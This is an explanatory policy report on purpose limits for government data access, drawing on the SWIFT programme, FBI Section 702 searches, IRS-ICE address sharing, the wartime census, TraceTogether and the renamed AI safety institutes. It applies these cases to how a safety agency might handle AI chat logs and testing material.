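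The Treasury first requests a category of messages, such as those of one type between certain countries in a given period. Europol must check that the request concerns terrorism or its financing, explains why the data is necessary, is as narrow as possible, and excludes payments within the single euro payments area. SWIFT hands over the messages only after Europol approves. Nearly all of the messages concern people who are not suspected of anything, so the agreement relies mainly on controls on the data after the handover.

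Article 5 allows the Treasury to process the data "exclusively" to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute terrorism or its financing, and bans data mining. For each search, the analyst must record a reason, based on existing information, to believe that the person searched for is linked to terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can examine searches in real time, ask for more justification and block any that appear to break the rules. The Treasury must delete messages within five years if no search has extracted them.

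An immigration agency looking for people with expired visas would get nothing from this database. Nor would police hunting a murderer with no terrorist connection, which is a real drawback. The Treasury may share what it finds only for counter-terrorism, and only as a lead, so the recipient has to gather its own evidence. Even these leads can be used only for the original purpose, whereas in the Spanish Banks case officials could follow leads into a different kind of investigation.

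### What the joint reviews show

The EU and the United States review the programme together every few years. The fourth review reported about 27,000 searches in the 22 months to December 2015, or roughly 1,200 a month. The sixth reported that the programme had produced more than 58,000 investigative leads between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*.

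Those leads suggest that the programme is useful, but they don't show whether analysts kept to its purpose. Blocked searches would be better evidence. The overseers have stopped some searches, typically because the terms were too broad, but a low number of blocks could mean either that analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient.

The reviewers aren't very independent. The European Commission says the review teams include its own staff, the US Treasury and representatives of two national data protection authorities. The Treasury therefore helps review itself, alongside the Commission, which negotiated the agreement. The number of messages SWIFT hands over is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the requests are narrow.

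The harshest findings came from a separate body of European data protection authorities, which inspected Europol's checks in November 2010. The Treasury's written requests were nearly identical and too abstract to verify. Treasury officials had explained some of them orally, on condition that Europol's staff took no notes. Europol had approved every request. It also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to want the data transfers to continue. In 2014, the United States refused to let the European Ombudsman read a later inspection report.

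In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had been accessing SWIFT's network directly. The European Parliament voted to suspend the agreement, but the Commission accepted American assurances and found no breach. If the leaks were right, the overseers were monitoring the Treasury's access while the NSA got in another way. No public evidence shows a Treasury analyst using the database for anything but terrorism investigations, but nearly everyone who could know works for a government or for SWIFT.

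### How data on foreigners came to be searched for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from phone, email and internet companies. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, but does not approve individual targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

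Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702. But if a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the agency collects the cousin's side of the conversation too. Two sets of rules then apply:

- **Minimisation procedures** restrict what agencies keep and pass on about Americans. A report normally refers to the cousin as "a U.S. person", and a reader who wants the name has to justify the request. The procedures must also let agencies pass on evidence of a crime, which makes them a gateway as well as a limit.
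- **Querying procedures** restrict searches of the raw data. An analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving other material.

Four agencies search Section 702 data, including the NSA, which also helps to test AI models. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, but its searches have caused most of the problems because it is both an intelligence service and a police force. After 2001, the government removed the "wall" between the two kinds of work. Until 2024, FBI staff could search the data for evidence of ordinary crimes as well as for foreign intelligence.

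The FBI's software made it easy to search Section 702 data by accident. Staff often searched many databases at once, and until 2021 the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), the designers chose this default so that nobody would miss a threat. Some employees didn't know they were searching intercepted communications. A batch tool also let staff search thousands of names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

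Justice Department auditors noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as applied, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but auditors still found improper searches in 2020 and 2021. These covered people arrested during the protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Auditors found a sufficient foreign link for only eight of the donor search terms.

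FBI staff were entitled to open the database, but the donor search itself broke the rules because they lacked a good enough reason for it.

### Did the FBI start complying, or start counting differently?

In the summer of 2021, the FBI began requiring staff to opt in to search Section 702 data and to get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. In April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned searches solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for duties in court cases.

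The figures below come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They cover searches that used terms likely to identify a "U.S. person", which can be a citizen, a permanent resident or a company.

| Period | FBI searches | Repeated terms counted? | Change in the rules |
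|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | Yes | None until the summer |
| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Yes | Opt-in, approval of large batches |
| December 2021 – November 2022 | 119,383 | No | Approval of sensitive searches |
| December 2022 – November 2023 | 57,094 | No | Escalating penalties for staff |
| December 2023 – November 2024 | 5,518 | No | The 2024 law |
| December 2024 – November 2025 | 7,413 | No | None of this size |

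The change in counting method explains only a little of the fall. The encyclopedia entry *FBI Section 702 query violations* gives the 2022 total as about 204,000 with repeats included, so removing them cut it by roughly two-fifths. The count fell 93% within 2021 under the old method and 94% between 2022 and 2025 under the new one.

The starting point was unusually high, though, because the first half of 2021 included about 1.9 million search terms for possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking American infrastructure. Without those terms, the fall within 2021 would be about 82%, which is still very large for a change of default.

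The count can also overstate the number of searches for Americans. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

A more serious doubt is that the FBI didn't count some searches. Agents could run a broad search and then use a filter to pick out particular people in contact with a foreign target. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, argues that this let the FBI search for Americans without counting, tracking or approving the searches. Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024 and concluded that using it counted as a new search. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the FBI then deactivated the filter, while The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, says its use is now recorded and restricted as a separate search.

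The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the filter probably did little harm, because its results mostly overlapped with those of the original search. That overlap is only partly reassuring, because someone scrolling through 4,000 messages from a terrorism case may never notice a cousin in Chicago, while someone who filters for the cousin's name will read everything the cousin wrote. The problem may also be continuing, since The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times report, says the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to tools agencies had built to process the raw messages.

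The fall in violations looks real too. One earlier violation involved searching for information on 19,000 donors. Auditors reviewed 9,089 searches labelled as concerning Americans in the year after the 2024 law and found 127 that broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the main legal test, more than half because of typing errors and only 18 because there weren't sufficient facts to justify the search.

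Still, the audit covers only searches that FBI staff label as concerning Americans. In a separate check of 10,667 searches labelled as concerning foreigners, auditors found 64 that should have carried the American label. These came from 18 field offices and one headquarters division over two or three months, so the whole FBI could have several hundred a year. The inspector general also relied on the Justice Department's judgement of each search and had only one year of data. He declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

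Some of the fall may come from staff not running useful searches. Justice Department officials suggested that forms, constant audits and fear of discipline discourage staff from searching. They also had anecdotal evidence that people were reading through the data by hand instead, which is slow and could expose more private messages than a precise search would. The remaining searches include some on victims. In 2025 the FBI used at least 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned, and at least 3,934 for people it was investigating.

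### What happened when the law expired

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because existing court orders and instructions to companies last until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had renewed its approval on 17 March, so the Brennan Center believes the programme can run until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

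The rules on searching still apply to the surviving orders, but under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its director in 2025.

Congress is now arguing about whether to renew Section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes an attempt to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), more than 25 civil society groups oppose this and want agencies to obtain a warrant or other court order before searching Section 702 data for Americans. A federal district court has held that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, and the Congressional Research Service's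 *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the ruling as the first of its kind. The case then went to a federal appeals court for the second time.

A warrant requirement would have someone outside the agency make the decision. The main objection is that warrants require probable cause, which the FBI will often lack at the start of an investigation and may never have about a hacking victim. An exception for victims would partly address this objection. But a requirement that covered only Americans would not protect foreigners, and most users of an American chatbot may well live abroad.

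Congress has also widened the permitted purposes. The 2024 law added drug trafficking as a ground for collection and required procedures that let at least one agency use the data to vet every foreigner who applies to travel to the United States. Such vetting would once have looked like a secondary use, but it is now one of the programme's legal functions.

### The ban on spying for companies

President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 covers signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, including under Section 702. It lists twelve legitimate objectives. Under the order, agencies may collect foreign companies' commercial information or trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners, not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

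This clause is the closest thing in American intelligence rules to a ban on using secrets for industrial policy, but it has gaps. It restricts why agencies collect information but doesn't expressly cover how they use it later. If the NSA intercepted a French developer's training methods to judge whether its model could help an enemy army, the collection would be lawful. An official who later mentioned the methods to an American rival could argue that the clause didn't apply, though other rules on sharing intelligence might. The clause also protects only foreign companies and covers only signals intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a model that a developer hands over for testing.

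Enforcement depends mostly on the government's own lawyers, inspectors general and civil liberties officers. The order also lets people in approved countries complain, first to an official under the Director of National Intelligence and then to a special review court inside the executive branch. But the complainant must be an individual whose privacy or civil liberties were harmed, so a company that lost a trade secret would probably have no claim. Even a successful complainant doesn't learn whether American agencies had them under surveillance.

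The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is supposed to check the order from outside. In September 2025 it reported that agencies had updated their policies to comply, which is weaker evidence than an inspection of what they collected and why. The board has five seats. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and only one member, Beth Williams, remained when its staff published their Section 702 report in April 2026. Without a quorum, the board couldn't vote on the report.

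This matters in Europe too, because officials there cited the board's oversight when they allowed companies to send personal data to the United States. It also makes the board's favourable findings on Section 702 less persuasive. Those findings match the inspector general's and the surveillance court's, but a full board might have published a dissent, as members did in 2023.

### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

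In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic, which Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed. The Court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, and someone independent must supervise it and review it afterwards.

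The Court looks at whether national law clearly defines:

- the grounds for bulk interception
- when the state may intercept a person's communications
- how it authorises interception
- how analysts select, examine and use the material
- the precautions for sharing it
- how long interception and storage may last, and when the state must delete material
- how an independent authority supervises compliance, and its powers
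- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers.

British law lacked important controls at the start of the process. A minister approved the warrants, the applications didn't describe the types of search terms, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for terms linked to identifiable people. The Court praised Britain's commissioner and the tribunal that could investigate complaints, but held that they couldn't make up for the missing controls.

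The list would be a sensible test for a European law on access to developers' chat logs, although the judgment doesn't bind the United States and a week of logs that a developer hands over isn't bulk interception. Article 78 of the AI Act, for example, has very little on how officials select and use what they receive.

### Controls before and after a search

The FBI tried several kinds of control in turn, which allows a rough comparison.

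| Control | When it applies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Court order to read results of certain crime-only searches (2018) | After the search, before reading | By September 2021 the FBI had never asked for one, despite several cases that required it |
| Written reason (2019) | Before reading results | Serious violations continued, and staff could pick a reason from a menu |
| Opt-in (2021) | Before the search | Searches fell by 93% within the year, or about 82% without the hacking victims |
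| Approval by a supervisor or lawyer (2024) | Before the search | 49 searches lacked a lawyer's approval in the first year, nearly half of them in the first two months |
| Audit of every search labelled American (2024) | Up to 180 days afterwards | Auditors found 127 violations among 9,089 searches |

The evidence favours controls that apply before the search, especially when software enforces them. The requirement for a court order also came early enough to protect people's messages, but an agent could ignore it. After 2024, the system wouldn't run a search if the agent selected "evidence of a crime" as the sole purpose. A dishonest agent can still select another purpose, so the block mainly prevents mistakes, but most recorded violations seem to have been mistakes or misunderstandings.

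It is better to stop an improper search than to audit it later, because nobody can undo one. An audit after six months may lead to discipline or deletion, but the agent has already read the donor's emails. The Treasury's overseers can stop a search in real time, though this requires people with clearance to watch every day. That is feasible for 1,200 searches a month but would have been impractical for the FBI's three million in half a year.

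Audits showed that the earlier controls were failing. Justice Department reviewers found the misuse of batch searches, the effect of the old default and the uncounted filter. The department's Office of the Inspector General concluded that oversight had brought past problems to light. Audits can also deter misuse, since an agent who expects one may think harder before searching. The reforms overlapped so much that nobody can say how much of the fall after 2022 came from approvals and how much from the deterrent effect of audits.

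A safety agency could apply most of this to chat logs. It could exclude account details from searches by default, require analysts to give a reason in their own words, and have someone outside the team approve any large batch. The visa search would need such a batch, so it would go to a lawyer before anyone could run it.

Purpose limits are harder to apply to model weights, because a prompt doesn't have to name a person or a database. A request to find flaws in a router could be a safety test or preparation for an attack, and the reviewer who types it would normally also label its purpose. At the FBI, mislabelled searches escaped both advance approval and the full audit, so an AI agency's auditors would need to sample the prompts that staff had marked as routine.

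## What happens when a later government wants the data for something else?

Auditors can catch reviewers who break a purpose limit, but they can't do much if a later government changes what the limit allows. A government can read an exception more broadly, repeal the limit, rely on a general power that the limit didn't exclude, or give the agency that holds the data a new mission. Each has happened in the United States, Britain or Singapore.

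### Taxpayers' addresses and immigration enforcement

American tax records have unusually strong protection. Congress tightened section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House attempts to harass people on an "enemies list". The section makes returns and related information confidential, with exceptions that include criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Investigators need a court order to get information the taxpayer supplied, such as an income figure. If the information came from elsewhere, such as papers that police seized in a raid, the head of their agency can request it in writing under section 6103(i)(2). That information may go only to staff "personally and directly engaged in" the investigation, and "solely" for use in it.

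This exception therefore allows disclosure but also limits how the information can be used. In 1982 Congress added that, under this exception, a taxpayer's name and address don't count as information the taxpayer supplied. In *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026), District Judge Talwani cites a 1982 memo in which the president's counsel explained the change by saying that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) couldn't hand over someone's papers without revealing whose they were.

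The IRS didn't take this as permission to give out addresses alone, and it instructed staff in its manual to reject such requests. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the appeals judge Edwards (2026) quotes the IRS as saying in 2017 that it had no authorisation to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Immigrants without legal status owe tax like everyone else, and millions of non-citizens filed returns relying on such assurances.

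In February 2025, ICE asked the IRS to help locate about 700,000 people with final removal orders. In April, the two agencies signed an agreement that relied on section 6103(i)(2), an exception that covers criminal investigations but not civil matters. Deportation is normally a civil matter, but wilfully staying more than 90 days after a final removal order is a crime, and ICE's parent department asserted that everyone concerned was under criminal investigation. Ten days after signing, the IRS deleted the instruction about addresses from its manual.

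On 5 June, ICE requested the addresses of 7.6 million people, which it called "the full alien population". The IRS refused within two days. It also found a second request, for about 7.3 million people, deficient because ICE had given no specific reasons and named no investigators. The IRS agreed to a third request, made on 27 June for about 1.28 million people, and on 7 August it sent ICE addresses for 47,289 of them, just under 4%.

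The IRS checked ICE's requests poorly. The law requires a request to include the taxpayer's address, but the IRS matched 90% of these people by name and tax number, without comparing addresses. It accepted any five- or nine-digit number in place of a postcode. A judge observed that ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an answer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS later admitted that some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street. The IRS estimated that such faults affected less than 5% of the addresses it disclosed.

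ICE had named one senior official as the recipient of all the data, but the addresses went to technical staff, who compared them with ICE's own records and identified about 33,000 updated addresses. The data then stayed on one employee's or contractor's computer. ICE said it had done nothing further with it.

### What the courts allowed

The rulings come from two lawsuits in Washington and one in Massachusetts. All are preliminary.

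| Date | Court and case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Washington district court, *Centro* | Refused an emergency order against sharing |
| 12 May 2025 | Same court and case | Refused to block the agreement |
| 21 November 2025 | Washington district court, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | Barred the IRS from sharing except in strict compliance with section 6103(i)(2) |
| 27 January 2026 | Massachusetts district court | Declined to add a second order against the IRS |
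| 5 February 2026 | Same court | Barred ICE from viewing or using the addresses |
| 24 February 2026 | Washington appeals court, *Centro* | Upheld the refusal of May 2025 |
| 26 February 2026 | Washington district court, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | Found that the IRS's admission confirmed its earlier finding of a violation |
| 8 September 2026 | Washington appeals court, *Center for Taxpayer Rights* | Upheld the order against the IRS |

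The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. At a hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target almost anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The two appeals rulings in Washington are consistent because they addressed different questions. In February, the judges considered only the text of the agreement, which repeated the law's conditions. They held that the law probably lets the IRS disclose an address alone, whatever its manual used to say. In September, a panel of the same court considered what the IRS had done. It found that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the law because it didn't require a real address or restrict the data to the people investigating each case, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing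 taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

So the limit partly held. The old policy against address-only requests is gone, and ICE could probably obtain addresses lawfully by sending proper requests with a named investigator for each person. But those conditions make it very hard to request a million addresses at once, and they stopped the programme after one batch.

The government has a reasonable argument that people with final removal orders have already had their cases decided, and that Congress made it a crime for them to wilfully stay. The judges called its complaint that the order would hamper criminal investigations "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

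ICE officers decide during a single investigation whether to prosecute someone or just deport them, so Talwani couldn't see how they would use an address for prosecution and ignore it for deportation. Proper paperwork wouldn't solve this problem. The FBI's double role as police force and intelligence service caused a similar one.

A law that lets a safety agency pass chat logs to criminal investigators seems to allow a search for one violent suspect but not a search for people with expired visas. A later government could get round that limit by declaring that everyone on its list of visa holders is under criminal investigation for some crime.

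### The wartime census

A legislature can also remove a limit. In 1940, American law forbade the Census Bureau to release information that identified individuals. Congress set that rule aside in March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The scholars Anderson and Seltzer describe how section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act let the commerce secretary hand over individual census records. The purpose had to be connected with "the conduct of war", and the bureau helped lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

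That spring, the army began forcing Japanese Americans on the West Coast into camps, which eventually held about 120,000 people. In 2000, Anderson and Seltzer showed that the bureau had released block-by-block figures that pointed officials to Japanese American neighbourhoods in seven states. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, told LAist in *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that these figures "revealed no one's individual identity", but the army learned from them which blocks to visit.

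The bureau apologised for sharing the figures, but it had no records of releasing names, and whether it had done so remained in dispute until 2007. Anderson and Seltzer found the proof in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who received other agencies' requests under the 1942 Act (Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes the search). In August 1943, the Secret Service was investigating threats against President Roosevelt and asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington. The bureau supplied information on 79 people within seven days, according to HeraldNet. Seltzer thought this speed suggested a well-established routine, but the records don't show that the bureau released names from other parts of the country.

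Fordham University reports that the researchers concluded the bureau broke no law. A right to sue for breach of census secrecy would therefore have been useless. The Act's end date restored the old rule when the provision expired in 1947, but the camps had already closed.

In the same way, Congress could set aside a ban on reusing data from model reviews, especially during a war in which AI mattered. The block figures also show why a rule that protects only identifiable people is weak. A safety agency could remove every name from its chat logs and still tell an immigration office in which neighbourhoods people ask most often about expired visas.

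### Singapore's contact-tracing promise

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in 2020 to trace COVID-19 infections by recording which users had been near each other. Ministers assured the public that the data would serve only that purpose. On 4 January 2021, a junior minister told parliament that police could obtain "any data", including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). The South China Morning Post reported that police had already done so after a murder in May 2020.

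The promise had never been law, so nobody had to repeal or reinterpret it before police could demand the data under their general power in the Criminal Procedure Code. The opposition leader, Singh (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, criticised the government for not realising that this power applied. Another opposition politician, Lim (2021), said in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that ministers could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start instead of giving "blanket assurances".

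On 1 February, the government introduced an urgent bill that allowed agencies to use personal contact-tracing data only for contact tracing or for investigating and prosecuting seven categories of serious crime. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* lists these as terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, weapons, drugs and escapes from custody. Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Ministers would have to return to parliament to add uses.

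The original promise therefore failed, and parliament replaced it with a weaker one that was legally binding. Police could no longer use the data to solve a burglary, but they could use it for purposes the public had been told were excluded. The minister argued that if the data could help stop an attack, members of parliament would not want police to ignore it (speech published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2021). That argument is hard to answer in a single case, which is a good reason to settle the exceptions before collecting the data.

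Even a list leaves some awkward cases. Two members of parliament asked what would happen if prosecutors later reduced a serious charge to a lesser one, or if the investigation revealed a separate minor offence. The law also didn't cover anonymised and aggregated data, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, so it wouldn't have prevented the release of neighbourhood figures like the US Census Bureau's.

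A testing agreement that says "safety purposes only" could fail in the same way, unless a statute made that limit override general police powers.

### When a safety institute changes its mission

A government can also keep the purpose limit as it is but change the work of the body that holds the material. Britain and the United States both did this to their AI safety institutes in 2025.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over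 Safety*, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the wider national security community, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration.

The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute had already studied weapons and cyberattacks, and Kyle's statement to parliament still mentioned risks from the models themselves (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Dropping bias narrowed the institute's mission. The new partners matter more for purpose limitation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* argues that the partnership with the defence laboratory signals a shift towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.

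The American institute's stated aims changed more. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed their testing agreements in August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute said its purpose was to "advance the science of AI safety". In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it has since changed its name again. NIST (2025) describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also gives it the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

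CIO Dive reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He also wanted the centre to use the department's expertise to find vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems. But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, quotes a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

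Neither government seems to have explained what happens to material that companies supplied under the earlier mission. By default, each renamed institute keeps it and needs no gateway to use it. Suppose a developer described its training methods to the American institute in 2024 to help it interpret a safety test. A year later, institute staff comparing American and Chinese models could find that description very useful. Whether they may use it depends mainly on the developer's unpublished agreement.

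There is no public evidence that either institute has reused old material in this way. But a clause that permits use "for the institute's functions" would allow more uses whenever those functions expanded. A safer clause would limit use to the purposes permitted on the day of the handover, much as the Supreme Court judged Monsanto's rights by the legal guarantees in force when the company submitted its data.

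### What would have slowed each change?

| Case | Deletion | Use bar overriding other laws | Right to sue | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses | Impractical, since the IRS needs addresses to collect tax | The law had a use bar, and its conditions partly held | Stopped further sharing after one batch | Press reports let groups sue before the handover |
| Wartime census | Would have left no names to release, but not removed the block figures | Congress could repeal it | Little use, since disclosure was lawful | Might have caused protest, but proof about names took 64 years |
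| TraceTogether | Would have limited what police could obtain | Missing at first, then added with exceptions | Little use without a law to enforce | A parliamentary answer led to a bill in four weeks |
| AI institutes | Would settle the question for old material | Useful if it fixed the purposes at handover | Depends on unpublished agreements | Lets developers ask for material back |

The right to sue was the most effective protection in the tax case, though it worked slowly. Groups went to court in March 2025, five months before the IRS sent the addresses, and lost the first rounds. A court stopped the sharing in November, in a different lawsuit. Immigrants without permanent residence generally can't sue under the Privacy Act, but the groups that sued could challenge the agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, some of them on their members' behalf. The November order also required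 the IRS to notify the court before making new disclosures. The appeals court approved of this requirement because an unlawful disclosure would be difficult or impossible to remedy afterwards.

Deletion is the only one of these protections that still works after a legislature changes its mind, because a new law can't recover chat logs that no longer exist. But the logs have to be deleted before anyone wants them, including any copies that other agencies hold. American tax law is meant to ensure this by requiring agencies to return tax information when they finish with it, or make it undisclosable. Deletion also makes safety work harder, because an agency that destroys its raw logs can't recheck an old finding when a new kind of attack appears. The agency may therefore want to keep the test results and delete the users' conversations.

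However, the agency should keep its record of who asked for the data, preferably with a copy somewhere else. Anderson and Seltzer could prove what the Census Bureau did with the names only because a clerk in its parent department had kept the requests on file.

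## When should a safety reviewer pass on what it finds?

The Census Bureau and the IRS shared too much, but a strict limit can stop an agency from sharing what it should. Suppose an analyst at the safety agency is counting requests about pathogens in the week of chat logs and comes across a user who has named a school, a day and a gun. If the law lets the agency use the logs only to study the chatbot, the analyst is not allowed to call the police.

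Hardly anyone would defend that result, and the case against strict limits starts from it. The analyst has already read the chat, so staying silent does little to protect the user's privacy. The pupils never agreed to the limit but would be harmed by it. Legislators also can't predict everything reviewers might find. And if a massacre followed and the public learned that a government office had known, parliament would probably scrap the limit, so even people who care mainly about privacy have a reason to want an exception.

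Americans who distrust purpose limits can point to a real disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran covert operations against domestic groups. Congress responded to this and other abuses in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Courts held that the government could use these intelligence warrants only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence. Without that limit, prosecutors could have used them to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. If the government broke the limit, a judge could throw out the resulting evidence.

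In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. Agents had consulted prosecutors so often that a Justice Department lawyer feared a judge might find that the agents had misused the warrants. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a staff study for the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, describes the written procedures that followed in July 1995. The procedures required the FBI to tell prosecutors when an intelligence investigation turned up signs of a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise on how to preserve a criminal case but couldn't direct the surveillance. The procedures didn't restrict sharing between FBI agents or cover information from the CIA or the NSA.

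Much less information was shared than the procedures allowed. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Justice Department office that presented warrant applications made itself the gatekeeper, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's applications if it couldn't control what prosecutors received. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe they couldn't share any intelligence with criminal investigators. Three official reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that information wasn't being shared, but the attorney general twice rejected reforms in late 2000, at least once because the gatekeeping office didn't agree to them.

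On 11 June 2001, an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. The analyst had NSA reports linking Khalid al Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. The analyst neither shared them nor asked for permission. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but didn't mention it. Mihdhar flew to New York on 4 July.

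The FBI began looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar in late August 2001. When an agent on the Cole case asked to help, an FBI analyst replied that he couldn't because of "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. The agent wrote back that "someday someone will die". The FBI gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Mihdhar became one of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission thought a bigger search might have found him, with some luck.

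### How much of the failure came from the rule?

The 1995 procedures explain very little of it directly. They didn't apply to NSA or CIA information or to sharing between agents. By late August, the NSA had also approved giving its reports to the Cole investigators. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Wall* (2009) quotes Grewe's conclusion that "there was no legal reason why the information could not have been shared". The warning on the NSA's reports was a real restriction in June, but the NSA had put it on all its reports about Osama bin Laden because sorting them was too much trouble.

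A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the special court's own orders had by then made the wall binding law. That was true of material from certain warrants, but the information about Mihdhar didn't come from them.

Most of the damage in these two episodes therefore came from officials exaggerating the rule, though the system encouraged them to. Agents could lose evidence, a warrant or a career by sharing too much, but they risked nothing by sharing too little. In March 2001 the special court banned an FBI supervisor over errors in warrant applications. An AI agency that punishes only improper sharing should expect its reviewers to behave the same way.

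In October 2001 Congress changed the law so that foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The special court tried to keep much of the wall, and the government brought the first appeal that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review had ever heard. *In re Sealed Case* (2002) held that neither the 1978 law nor the Constitution required these restrictions. The judges wrote that the line between intelligence and criminal investigation "generates dangerous confusion and creates perverse organizational incentives".

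Under the narrower limit that remained, the government couldn't use intelligence warrants solely to gather evidence of past crimes, or to investigate ordinary crimes unconnected with foreign intelligence. Agents who came across evidence of an ordinary crime by accident could pass it on.

Removing the wall also did harm, because it helped make it possible for the FBI to later misuse intercepted messages, such as by searching them for 19,000 political donors.

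### Three findings that a reviewer might make

| Finding | Who would want it | What silence could cost | What sharing could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs show a user who seems to be planning an attack | Police, the intended victims | Lives | Armed police visit someone who was writing a novel, and users stop confiding in chatbots |
| Tests reveal a serious flaw in widely used software | The software's maker, network defenders, intelligence agencies | Time to repair the flaw before criminals find it | A leak helps attackers, or an intelligence agency keeps the flaw for its own use |
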